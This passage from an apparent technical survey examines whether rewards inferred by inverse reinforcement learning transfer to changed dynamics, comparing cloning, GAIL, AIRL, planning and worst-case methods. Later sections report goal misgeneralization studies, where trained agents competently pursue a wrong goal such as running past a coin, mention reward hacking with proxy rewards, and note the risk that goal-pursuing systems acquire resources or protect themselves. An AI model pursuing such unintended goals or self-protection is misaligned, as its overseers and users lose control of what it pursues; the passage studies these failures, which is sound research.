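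Hoshino and colleagues attributed the failure of their frozen imitation policies to overfitting and not learning the underlying goal. A lack of training in the target environment would explain the failure equally well. Testing OPIRL's own source policy on the altered ants without retraining would have helped separate these explanations.

The extra training can be substantial. Arnob's training loop runs for a million steps. In some maze runs, an expert agent also acted for up to 100 steps before the learner took over, which gave the learner better starting points. Szot and colleagues needed 5 to 15 million steps to train new policies on AIRL's reward, even though the dynamics had not changed. Hoshino and colleagues do not separately report how much retraining they did in the target environment.

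### Imitation with practice in the target

A fairer comparison would also train the imitation method in the target, using the old recordings from the source. Suppose GAIL is trained this way in the two-door example. The recordings contain many visits to G, which the learner can reach in the target only by going right, but they also pair S with "left", so the learner can't match both. Without the entropy bonus, and counting the time after the episode ends, GAIL's divergence is smallest when the learner goes right about 30% of the time.

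If the recordings contain no actions, the learner can match only the states. In the target, an agent that goes right with probability p has an occupancy of 1/(1 + p) in S. The expert's occupancy there was 0.52, so the learner can match it only with p = 0.92. Re-optimizing on the correct reward gives the same policy, but matching states doesn't require extracting a reward or carrying it over. The discriminator still supplies a training signal, which the designer can discard afterwards.

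State matching relies on the same assumption as a state-only reward, so an agent trained with it would also choose the wrong door if the expert simply liked the left one.

Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, tested imitation under changed dynamics on four simulated robots. The learner received one recording of 1,000 states and no actions. It then trained in an environment with half the gravity, a robot twice as dense or three times the joint friction. Their standard training run lasted 5 million steps. An expert policy for the ant robot failed when they moved it to half gravity without retraining.

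Their method, I2L, keeps a small buffer of the learner's own best trajectories. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the target environment.
2. A separate network scores each new trajectory by how closely its states resemble the expert's. The five best so far stay in the buffer.
3. The learner imitates the buffer with AIRL.

The buffer contains actions that the learner took under the new dynamics, so AIRL has usable actions to imitate. The table compares I2L with GAIfO, a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input instead of states and actions.

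| Robot | GAIfO, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same dynamics | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L kept 79% or more of its score on three robots and about half on the ant. Simpler state matching was less reliable. On the denser HalfCheetah, the score of a GAIL version that matches single states fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. The results include no policy trained on the true reward under the new dynamics, so some of these losses may be unavoidable.

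Gangwani and Peng also trained ordinary GAIL and AIRL in the changed environments and gave them the expert's actions. Both generally did worse than I2L despite the additional data. Training in the new environment therefore helps less when the learner also tries to reproduce actions that no longer have the same effects.

These experiments show that a learner can adapt to new dynamics without a reward learned in the source environment. None of them compares state matching with a transferred reward in the same target environment and with the same number of steps.

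### A rough estimate of what the training is worth

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), allows a rough estimate of how much of the transfer retraining explains. Their method, RHIRL, learns a cost (a negative reward) for each state by planning a few steps ahead from states along the task and comparing the planned paths with the expert's. They changed the dynamics by adding random noise to the motor commands.

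In one experiment, costs and policies were learned without noise. Policies were then re-optimized on the learned costs in noisy environments, while GAIL's policy was kept fixed. In another experiment, GAIL was trained in the noisy environments on demonstrations from an expert that faced the same noise. The table combines results from both experiments and gives every score as a percentage of the expert's noise-free return.

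| Robot and noise | Expert in the noise | GAIL, frozen | GAIL, trained in the noise | f-IRL, re-optimized | RHIRL, re-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mild | 98% | 7% | 49% | 65% | 80% |
| Hopper, strong | 90% | 6% | 22% | 62% | 67% |
| Walker, mild | 90% | 2% | 58% | 60% | 80% |
| Walker, strong | 72% | 2% | 37% | 22% | 69% |
| Ant, mild | 57% | 0% | 23% | 35% | 55% |

Under mild noise, training GAIL in the target environment closed more than half of the gap between its frozen policy and RHIRL on Hopper and Walker. On Walker, the retrained GAIL policy did about as well as a policy trained on f-IRL's reward under mild noise, and better under strong noise.

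This is only an estimate, because GAIL also received new demonstrations, which the reward methods did not. But even without noise, GAIL was a worse imitator than RHIRL, reaching 50% of the expert's return on Walker compared with RHIRL's 99%, so some of the remaining gap has nothing to do with transfer. Motor noise is also a milder change than a moved wall, because the commands still have their old effects on average.

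### When the expert's states are out of reach

State matching works if some policy in the target environment can visit the expert's states about as often as the expert did. A change in dynamics can make this impossible. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose motors differ in strength or friction from the muscles of the person it imitates. There may then be no action that takes the robot from one of the person's states to the next.

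In a maze, matching the old states can keep the learner from the goal. Suppose the expert visits ten cells once each, and the episode ends at the tenth, the goal. In the target environment, a wall cuts this path after the fifth cell. The only remaining route takes 20 cells and shares just the first and last with the old one. A learner that takes this detour has a 10% overlap with the expert's state distribution. If it spreads its time evenly over the first five cells, the overlap is 50%. State matching would therefore favor staying in the first five cells over reaching the goal.

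If the agent remains at the goal until step 100, the expert spends almost all of its time there. The detour then has an 82% overlap with the expert's states, while the first five cells have only 5%, so the learner goes to the goal. The length of the recordings after the expert arrives can therefore affect how well state matching transfers.

A reward of 1 at the goal favors the detour in both cases. Inferring a reward could therefore have an advantage over matching states, but only if the learned reward ignores the route. In the navigation task of Szot and colleagues, AIRL's reward was high along the expert's paths, which would create the same problem.

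Several methods relax the matching instead. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) trains the learner to follow the expert's sequence of states as closely as it can. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) looks for a reachable state close to the expert's next one, and trains an "advisor" policy for the learner to imitate. *Learning from Observation* describes methods that score demonstrations by feasibility or discard those the learner cannot follow. These methods are better suited to a weaker motor than to a wall that blocks the only path, because a wall can make the nearest reachable state a dead end.

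### Learning the new dynamics from a little data

Practice in the target need not mean millions of steps there. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, use a small amount of target data to correct a simulator. Their algorithm, GARAT, borrows GAIL's adversarial training, but it imitates the target environment and not an expert:

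1. The current policy runs briefly in the target and records what each action does.
2. A second network, the action transformer, changes the policy's commands before they reach the simulator. It trains until a discriminator cannot tell the resulting transitions from the target's.
3. The policy retrains in the corrected simulator on the known reward.

In the two-door example, the action transformer would learn to swap "left" and "right". A policy retrained in the corrected simulator would go right. The swap could also correct the cloned policy directly, without a reward, by turning its "left" into "right" in the target environment. J-PARC makes a similar correction when it adjusts a cloned robot policy after a joint fault.

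With a few thousand target transitions, GARAT's policies performed about as well in most tests as policies trained directly in the target environment for a million steps. When the target was a high-fidelity simulator of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, GARAT reached over 80% of the best performance with 1,000 transitions, while the next best method reached at most 50% with 10,000.

All of these policies were trained on the true reward, so the experiment shows only how efficiently an agent can learn about new dynamics. An inferred reward could replace the true one, but its errors would remain. The correction also assumes that for every effect an action can have in the target environment, some action in the simulator has the same effect.

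### Planning with a learned reward

A planner can adapt without training a new policy. It samples many action sequences, uses a model to predict where each one leads, and scores the predicted states with the learned reward. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. With the correct reward and a model of the new layout, a planner in the two-door example goes right on its first try. If its model still describes the old layout, it goes left, as the clone does.

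Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained such a planner against a discriminator in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*. They tested it on a simulated car that drives to a goal about 14 meters away. The four demonstrations started within a meter of the origin, but the test placed the car anywhere in a 40-by-40-meter square, facing any direction. The planner reached the goal from far more of these positions than GAIL's frozen policy. Its rough model ignored slipping and suspension, so a model does not have to be exact to be useful.

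Han and colleagues credit the improvement to both learning the reward and using it after training. The planner also had a model of the car, which GAIL's policy lacked. The test changed the car's starting position but not the dynamics.

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) uses planning to correct a behavior clone. The clone, a diffusion policy that controls a robot arm from camera images, proposes the next eight actions. SAILOR then searches for changes to this plan, using a learned model and a learned reward. It beat the clone across 12 simulated tasks, and giving the clone 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. However, SAILOR practiced in the environment to train its model and reward, while the clone had no practice there. The tests also measured recovery from mistakes under fixed dynamics.

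Planners can also carry over assumptions about the old dynamics, because they look only a short distance ahead and need an estimate of what comes later. Han and colleagues' planner looks at most 3 meters ahead, while the route can be 15 times as long. Like SAILOR, it adds a learned value for the last state of each plan. That value summarizes what happened afterwards in the source environment. If a wall beyond the planner's horizon has moved, the value may still steer the planner toward the old opening.

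RHIRL has no separate value function, so when it plans only a few steps ahead, its learned cost may have to include the benefit of reaching states from which the expert later did well. That benefit would act like a shaping term from the source. Xu and colleagues raise the related concern that local planning may tie the cost to the planner used to learn it.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) has the agent learn its world model from its own experience. It also trains the reward on all past experience, because a reward trained only against the current policy would converge to a constant, as GAIL's does. After the dynamics change, a planner like this could in principle keep the reward and relearn the model, though it would also have to relearn its values.

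### When the target data are fixed

Hao and colleagues study the case where the learner cannot practice in the target environment and has only recordings from it. These recordings show which state each action led to, but they contain no rewards and need not come from an expert.

The resulting policy can be wrong because limited expert data from the source cause errors in the reward, and limited target data cause errors in the estimated effects of actions. With unlimited data, estimating the reward first and then planning with it gives the same answer as solving for the reward and the target's action values together. But when data are limited, any error left from fitting the source carries directly into the reward, and its effects add up over many steps of planning.

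A one-number example shows how a joint solution can correct this. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.5q, whose solution is 2, but the fit stops at 1.9. Putting 1.9 into the right-hand side gives 1.95, which is 0.05 more than the fit. Dividing this mismatch by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.1, the amount missing from the fit. The joint method implicitly makes this kind of correction, so small fitting errors in the source largely cancel. It cannot correct errors in the estimated dynamics, because they make the mismatch itself wrong. It also has to solve a larger problem, and Hao and colleagues caution that it will not always do better on a finite dataset.

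They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatments. The learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each, or half a million recorded steps in the target. At the lowest level of randomness in the target policy, the joint method reduced the squared error in action values from 5.41 to 3.17 and the error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7.

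The policies themselves barely improved. Their loss compared with the best policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168, and the gains were also small at two higher levels of randomness. A policy depends only on the differences between action values, so an error that affects all actions in a state equally doesn't change it. The experiment supports the theory about value errors, but it gives little reason to expect much better treatment decisions. It also didn't test a cloned policy, so it doesn't measure how much better a transferred reward is than copying.

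### What the reward and the retraining each contribute

Arnob's maze experiment shows that transfer can depend on which parts of the policy are retrained, even when the reward stays the same. In one version, the policy combined several smaller networks, and a gating network set the weight of each. After the maze's opening moved, training only a new gating network failed because it could only reweight the old skills. Retraining the smaller networks as well solved the maze, so the old reward still worked for the new route.

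Retraining alone is not enough for transfer. In the original AIRL maze, retraining succeeded with the state-only reward and failed with the action-dependent one.

The reward is therefore the standard for judging behavior in the target environment, and retraining or planning finds behavior that meets it. The expert's recorded states can sometimes serve as the standard instead, as they did for I2L. An inferred reward is most useful when the old route is no longer available and the learner must identify which of the expert's states mattered.

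## When the inferred reward carries a wrong goal

A learned reward can pass a transfer test and still differ from the expert's when two possible goals coincide in every demonstration. Suppose an expert plays a video game in which a coin is always at the end of the level. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end explain the expert's play equally well. They lead to different behavior only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

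### A coin behind the door

Adding one state to the two-door example shows this. In the source, the left door now leads to a room C that contains a coin. The only way out of C is a slide down to the exit E, where the episode ends. The expert may want the coin (a reward of 1 in C) or the exit (a reward of 2 in E). With γ = 0.5, C is worth 1 under either reward, so the expert goes left 92% of the time in both cases, as before.

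| Target layout | Re-optimized on the coin reward | Re-optimized on the exit reward | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is blocked, right leads to C | Right, 92% | Right, 92% | Left, 92% |
| Left leads to C, right leads straight to E | Left, 99% | Right, 99% | Left, 92% |

In the first layout, where the doors have swapped, both rewards transfer perfectly, so this test cannot show which one the algorithm has learned. The two rewards produce different results in the second layout. If the expert wanted the coin but the algorithm returned the exit reward, the re-optimized agent collects the coin in fewer than 1% of episodes. The clone collects it in 92%, because the old door still happens to lead to the coin.

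AIRL's state-only restriction does not help distinguish the two rewards, since both depend only on the state. The uniqueness theorem does not apply either, because in the source E can only follow C and so is not linked to the other states. Any reward with r(S) = 0 and r(C) + 0.5 r(E) = 1 fits the expert. Moving reward from E to C is a form of potential shaping that a state-only reward can represent here. Neither more recordings from the source nor an expert in the swapped layout would show which reward is correct, because the coin and the exit coincide in both. The observer needs demonstrations from a layout that separates them.

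The two failures also look different. After the doors swap, the clone walks into a wall and usually achieves nothing for several tries, which anyone watching would notice. An agent with the wrong reward goes straight to the wrong room, and further training makes it do so more reliably.

### Goal misgeneralization

Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward for reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin to random positions without further training, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

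Rohin Shah and colleagues described more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

The agents in these experiments trained on the true reward, not an inferred one, but their policies learned to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. An IRL method could therefore infer the coin reward correctly and still train a source policy that runs to the end of the level. Re-optimizing on the coin reward in the new levels could correct that policy, but re-optimizing would not help if the inferred reward were itself for reaching the end.

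A frozen policy can also pursue a wrong goal competently, as the CoinRun agents did. A cloned policy could in principle do the same if it is capable enough to keep functioning in the new environment.

### MAGICAL and later tests

Most early transfer tests used tasks too simple to separate coinciding goals. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Sam Toyer and colleagues point out that the expert's intent in the standard robot simulations is often just to run forward. They built eight tasks in a two-dimensional world where a robot with a gripper moves colored blocks. In one task, the robot has to push all the blocks into a line. In another, it has to push every block that matches a colored region into that region.

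All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement. Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings, such as thinking color matters when it does not, so that a person could infer the goal. They then tested the learner on variants that each change one thing, such as the objects' positions, colors, shapes or number. One variant slightly changes friction and motor strength. All episodes of a task have the same length, so an early ending cannot reveal the goal.

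Behavior cloning and GAIL were trained on camera images from 10 demonstrations per task, with five runs each. The table shows scores averaged over all tasks, where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is a perfect result.

| Test condition | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New colors | 0.39 | 0.27 |
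| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With a completely new layout, scores were close to zero on all but the simplest tasks. When the task was to remove the odd block from its region, the robot drove in much the same arc wherever it started. When the blocks had new colors, it sometimes froze or drove the wrong way. These policies mostly failed by achieving nothing, and few failures looked like competent pursuit of another goal.

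One success came from using a camera view centered on the robot. Policies for driving into a goal region then tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and drive forward, which works from almost anywhere. With a fixed view of the workspace, they often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. The designer's choice of inputs affected which rule the policy learned, just as it determined whether the two-door agent could see the open door.

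Training on several tasks at once lowered GAIL's score on new colors from 0.27 to 0.11, and Toyer and colleagues suggest that the policy may have used color to tell the tasks apart. They also tried apprenticeship learning, an older method related to IRL, but it performed poorly on most tasks. MAGICAL therefore shows how the policies from BC and GAIL failed, but not whether re-optimizing on an inferred reward would have done better.

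These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and learned from only 10 recordings. Newer robot policies, such as the *RoboSeed* model, handle many changes in appearance and position. But *LIBERO-Plus* also found that the robot models it tested tended to ignore the written instruction. This is another case where two cues coincide, because if a familiar scene indicates the task, a model can do well in training without using the instruction.

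Villin and colleagues tested more directly how ambiguity about the reward affects transfer. They first made sets of ten environments that all reveal the same information about the reward. Within these sets, imitation methods did about as well as reward learning. As the environments became more diverse, behavior cloning, GAIL and IRL all stopped improving if they learned from only one environment.

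### When the model of the expert is wrong

An IRL algorithm can also infer the wrong goal by misinterpreting demonstrations that would otherwise reveal the right one. To infer a reward from actions, the algorithm needs a model of how the expert chooses them. The usual models assume that the expert either always takes the best action or follows an entropy-regularized policy. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these models are well known to be wrong in most applications. For example, a driver who has never heard of a tunnel will seem to dislike tunnels if the model assumes that drivers know every route.

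*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. It also covers errors in parameters such as the discount factor. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

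A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an expert stands at a fork between two one-way paths. Café A is one step away, café B is 50 steps away, and the expert chooses each half the time. If the expert's γ is 0.95, B must be worth 1/0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 12.3 times as much as A. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 infers that B is worth only 1.6 times as much.

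That error does not matter until the environment changes. Suppose a new shortcut reaches B in one step half the time and otherwise ends the episode. With the true reward, the shortcut is worth 6.2 times as much as going to A, so the expert would take it. With the inferred reward, it is worth only 0.8 times as much, so the learner goes to A. More data from the original fork, however much, would not correct the mistake.

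This is compatible with Villin and colleagues' result that an imperfect expert adds an error only in proportion to its suboptimality, because a small error in a parameter can make the expert look highly suboptimal. With the true reward and γ = 0.99, an expert who chooses A half the time gives up about 43% of the available reward, so the guarantee is weak in this example even though the two discount factors differ by only 0.04.

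*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that such errors can be reduced by adding detail to the model of the expert by hand or by learning the model from data. Another approach is to assume less about the expert, for example only that its return is within some margin of the best possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also does not require an optimal expert. Weaker assumptions are less likely to exclude the true reward, but they leave more wrong rewards that fit the demonstrations.

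### Rewards that hold across demonstrators

Demonstrations from several people can help separate a shared goal from personal habits. If most drivers take the coastal road to work, an algorithm that pools all the trips may learn a reward for being on that road. A reward for arriving at work would also explain the trips on other roads.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) turns this idea into a penalty. The method keeps each expert's recordings separate and multiplies the learned reward by a number w, fixed at 1. If a different w would fit one expert's recordings better, the reward is too strong or too weak for that expert. For each expert, the penalty is the squared slope of that expert's loss with respect to w, at w = 1. A feature that explains one expert's behavior well and another's poorly therefore raises the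 penalty.

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the penalty in a grid where three groups of experts take different routes to the same corner, with far more recordings of one route than of the others. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward that overfitted the recorded routes. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes and guided the agent better toward the corner. They suggest that this reward would also work better than the ordinary one in a grid with added obstacles, but they did not test this.

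They then added the penalty to AIRL on five simulated robots. They learned a reward from 10 recordings per robot, changed the robot's body mass at random, and trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps. The table gives average true returns over five runs. It also includes a version with a standard smoothness penalty, which keeps the learned function from changing too abruptly between similar inputs.

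| Robot | AIRL | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty improved on plain AIRL for every robot. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, however, the smoothness penalty achieved most or all of that gain without information about who gave which demonstration. The invariance penalty had a clearer advantage on Ant and Humanoid, although results on Ant varied widely between runs. Plain AIRL may also have been a weak baseline, because Ovinnikov and colleagues trained it with SAC, which Zhang and colleagues found to produce rewards that transfer poorly. The invariance penalty also helped when Ovinnikov and colleagues used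 GAIL's discriminator as the reward, but on all five robots the returns stayed below those of AIRL with the same penalty.

These robot tests provide little evidence about wrong goals. The "diverse" demonstrations came from pretrained policies with random noise added to some actions, so they did not represent people with different preferences. Changing body mass also does not distinguish the goal of running forward from any plausible alternative. The experiment included no frozen policy for comparison, and Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set this strength.

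Even a perfect version of the method could not distinguish between goals that coincide for every demonstrator. If the coin is at the end of the level for all of them, a reward for reaching the end fits their behavior as well as a reward for getting the coin.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, most IRL algorithms return one of them. Lazzati and Metelli instead look for the policy with the lowest average loss over all the rewards that fit. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so that policy is the best one for the average reward.

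The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so averaging over it requires limiting their size. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They limit the values and advantages instead, which gives every policy the same weight.

For an entropy-regularized expert, the average reward is log π(a|s), up to scale. The terms in v cancel in the formula from Cao and colleagues because for each v the set also contains −v. This leaves the log-policy reward, which reproduces the clone. For an expert who always takes the best action, the average reward in each state the expert visited is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others.

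Lazzati and Metelli tested both kinds of expert on a grid where the target environment reverses the effect of the four arrow actions. Policies planned on the average reward tended to repeat the expert's actions, which now moved the agent in the opposite direction. If an observer assumes nothing about the form of the reward and wants the lowest average loss, the best choice is a reward for repeating what the expert did. To prefer reaching the same place instead, the observer needs another assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

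### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a more cautious rule. For each possible choice x, such as a policy, they find the fitting reward r under which x loses the most, and then select the x that makes this worst loss as small as possible:

min over x of max over r of L(r, x).

For transfer to new dynamics, L is the policy's suboptimality in the target environment if r is the true reward.

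In the second coin layout, suppose the agent goes left with probability p. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, it loses 0.5(1 − p) if the expert wanted the coin and 0.5p if the expert wanted the exit. The worst loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. An agent that always pursued one goal would lose 0.5 if the expert wanted the other. The cautious agent therefore chooses between the doors with equal probability, which limits the worst loss but means that it reliably pursues neither goal.

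The designer can use the size of the worst loss to judge whether the demonstrations are informative enough for the intended use. Here, demonstrations from the second layout would show which goal the expert had and remove the need to hedge.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for this rule, Rob-ReL, handles a simpler problem than transfer: estimating how much an agent prefers one given policy to another. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road with three kinds of objects, using six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and several comparisons. The true difference in return between always steering right and always steering left was 0.39. Rewards that fit the feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not determine which policy the agent preferred. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward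 that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

Choosing a whole policy for a new environment in this way is harder. In their work on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli note that the worst-case problem is generally hard to solve computationally and that its solution can be too conservative. The problem also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

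There is some evidence that worst-case training is practical for related problems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers agents that train on an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. In several environments, policies trained against the worst reward consistent with the stand-in had better worst-case performance than policies trained with ORPO, an earlier method. The designer in that problem starts with a stand-in reward and partly knows how it relates to the true one, whereas an IRL method has to infer a reward from the expert's behavior.

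## Whether adapting to changed dynamics shows goal pursuit

The transfer experiments are also relevant to a debate about AI risk. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous in situations its designers did not anticipate. For example, it may acquire resources or protect itself to achieve its goal. If copying an expert cannot produce such a system, designers could limit the danger by training only on demonstrations, and the systems to worry about would be those trained on a reward.

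### The argument from broken clones

The argument is about changes in dynamics that stop the expert's actions from achieving the expert's goal. A cloned policy repeats those actions and fails, so it apparently never had the goal. A learner that re-optimizes on an inferred reward finds new actions that achieve it. On this view, copying does not produce goals that carry over to new dynamics, and a system comes to pursue goals only when someone infers or writes a reward.

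Adapting to changed dynamics is most convincing as evidence of goal pursuit when all the demonstrations come from one environment. More data cannot help the clone in the two-door example. Retraining AIRL in the 2017 maze worked only when the reward depended on the state alone, so the retraining by itself does not explain the success.

However, without retraining, the policy that AIRL learns in the source environment hits the wall as often as the behavior-cloned policy. If failing after the dynamics change shows that a policy has no goal, then the AIRL policy has none either, even if AIRL inferred the correct reward. The experiment separates frozen policies from retrained ones, not methods that copy behavior from methods that infer a reward.

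An inferred reward also may not contain the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. An extreme case is the reward that fits the two-door expert's behavior but gives 0.5 for going left and nothing for reaching G.

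Failure is also weak evidence that a system has no goal. A person who wants to reach G but has not heard about the swap would try the left door first too. A system's behavior is more informative once it has had a chance to learn about the change.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues build a causal definition of agency on this idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

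The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, so choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing left becomes better. A mouse that learns of the change and switches direction is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

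Kenton and colleagues' formal test pairs each variable in a causal model with the rule that produces it. The rule for the mouse's position includes the slip probability, and the rule for its choice is its policy. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether the policy changes in response. The system must have some way to learn of the change, such as repeated trials. If the experimenter changes the rule only after the policy is fixed, as in a frozen-policy test, even a perfect optimizer cannot adapt.

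Further interventions show what the system is adapting for. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the slip probability, so its position is only a means of getting the cheese.

The table applies the basic test to several systems from the two-door example. The optimizers and the cloning procedures run again after the doors swap.

| System | Choice after the doors swap | Adapts |
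|---|---|---|
| Frozen clone | Left, 92% | No |
| Frozen AIRL policy | Left, 92% | No |
| Optimizer with the true reward | Right, 92% | Yes |
| Optimizer with the log-policy reward | Left, 92% | No |
| Cloning from the old recordings | Left, 92% | No |
| Cloning from an expert who gives new demonstrations | Right, 92% | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning. They generally do not count the trained policy as an agent, because it stays the same when its actions have new effects, but they do count the training process. Similarly, they argue that if someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

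Behavior cloning can adapt to changed dynamics if the expert is live, because the expert adapts and the clone copies the new behavior. Once AIRL has learned a good reward, an optimizer can use it to adapt the policy without the expert. This requires both the reward and the optimizer, so a company that deploys only the frozen policy does not get this ability.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that, under this definition, the same causal structure can contain an agent or not, depending on which variables the modeler labels as rules. Suppose a clone can see which door is open and has learned to take the open one. If the modeler labels the door layout as a rule of the environment, the clone's choices change with the rule, as the definition requires. If the modeler treats the layout as an ordinary observation, the clone has one fixed policy and does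 not meet that requirement.

### Scoring a policy by the goal that predicts it

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behavior.

To score a policy π against a given reward, they consider the entropy-regularized policies π_β for that reward, from completely random to optimal. The parameter β corresponds to 1/λ. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

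MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ_t (log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/k))],

where k is the number of actions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that always takes the only best action scores log k per decision. If a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

If each episode in the two-door example is a single choice, the clone's MEG score for reaching G in the source environment is about 0.4 out of a possible 0.69. The expert and the frozen AIRL policy get the same score, because MEG depends on the policy and its environment, not on the training method. By this measure, a clone of a goal-directed expert is as goal-directed as the expert as long as the environment stays the same.

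After the swap, the clone still scores 0.4, because MEG allows β to be negative and a policy that avoids G predicts the clone's choices equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give a score of −0.4. Neither version can predict from the source alone what will happen after the swap. They acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

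It is also hard to separate means from ends with MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the policy's MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. In the coin example, the choice of door affects the exit only through the coin room. In the source, MEG therefore always gives at least as much evidence that the agent's goal is to be in the coin room as that its goal is to reach the exit.

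On a 4-by-10 grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 for the true reward but stayed near 34 for the best-fitting reward they could find. This happened because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its behavior better. An observer who inferred this narrower goal would be wrong about what to do if a wall later blocked the nearest squares.

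The choice of outcomes also matters. If the reward can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some reward favors whatever the policy does. Likewise, if a clone randomizes, the log-policy reward predicts the clone's behavior in every environment without depending on any outcome.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

To adapt without retraining, a policy must already contain information about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent receives a description of each change and does nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policy. The model specifies which variables affect which others, and how strongly. It becomes exact as the agent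 approaches optimality.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent bets on which of two doors is open, and someone tells it how often an extra lock will keep the left door shut. If an optimal agent switches its bet to the right door once the lock is on half the time, the left door must normally be open twice as often as the right one. With enough questions of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the whole model.

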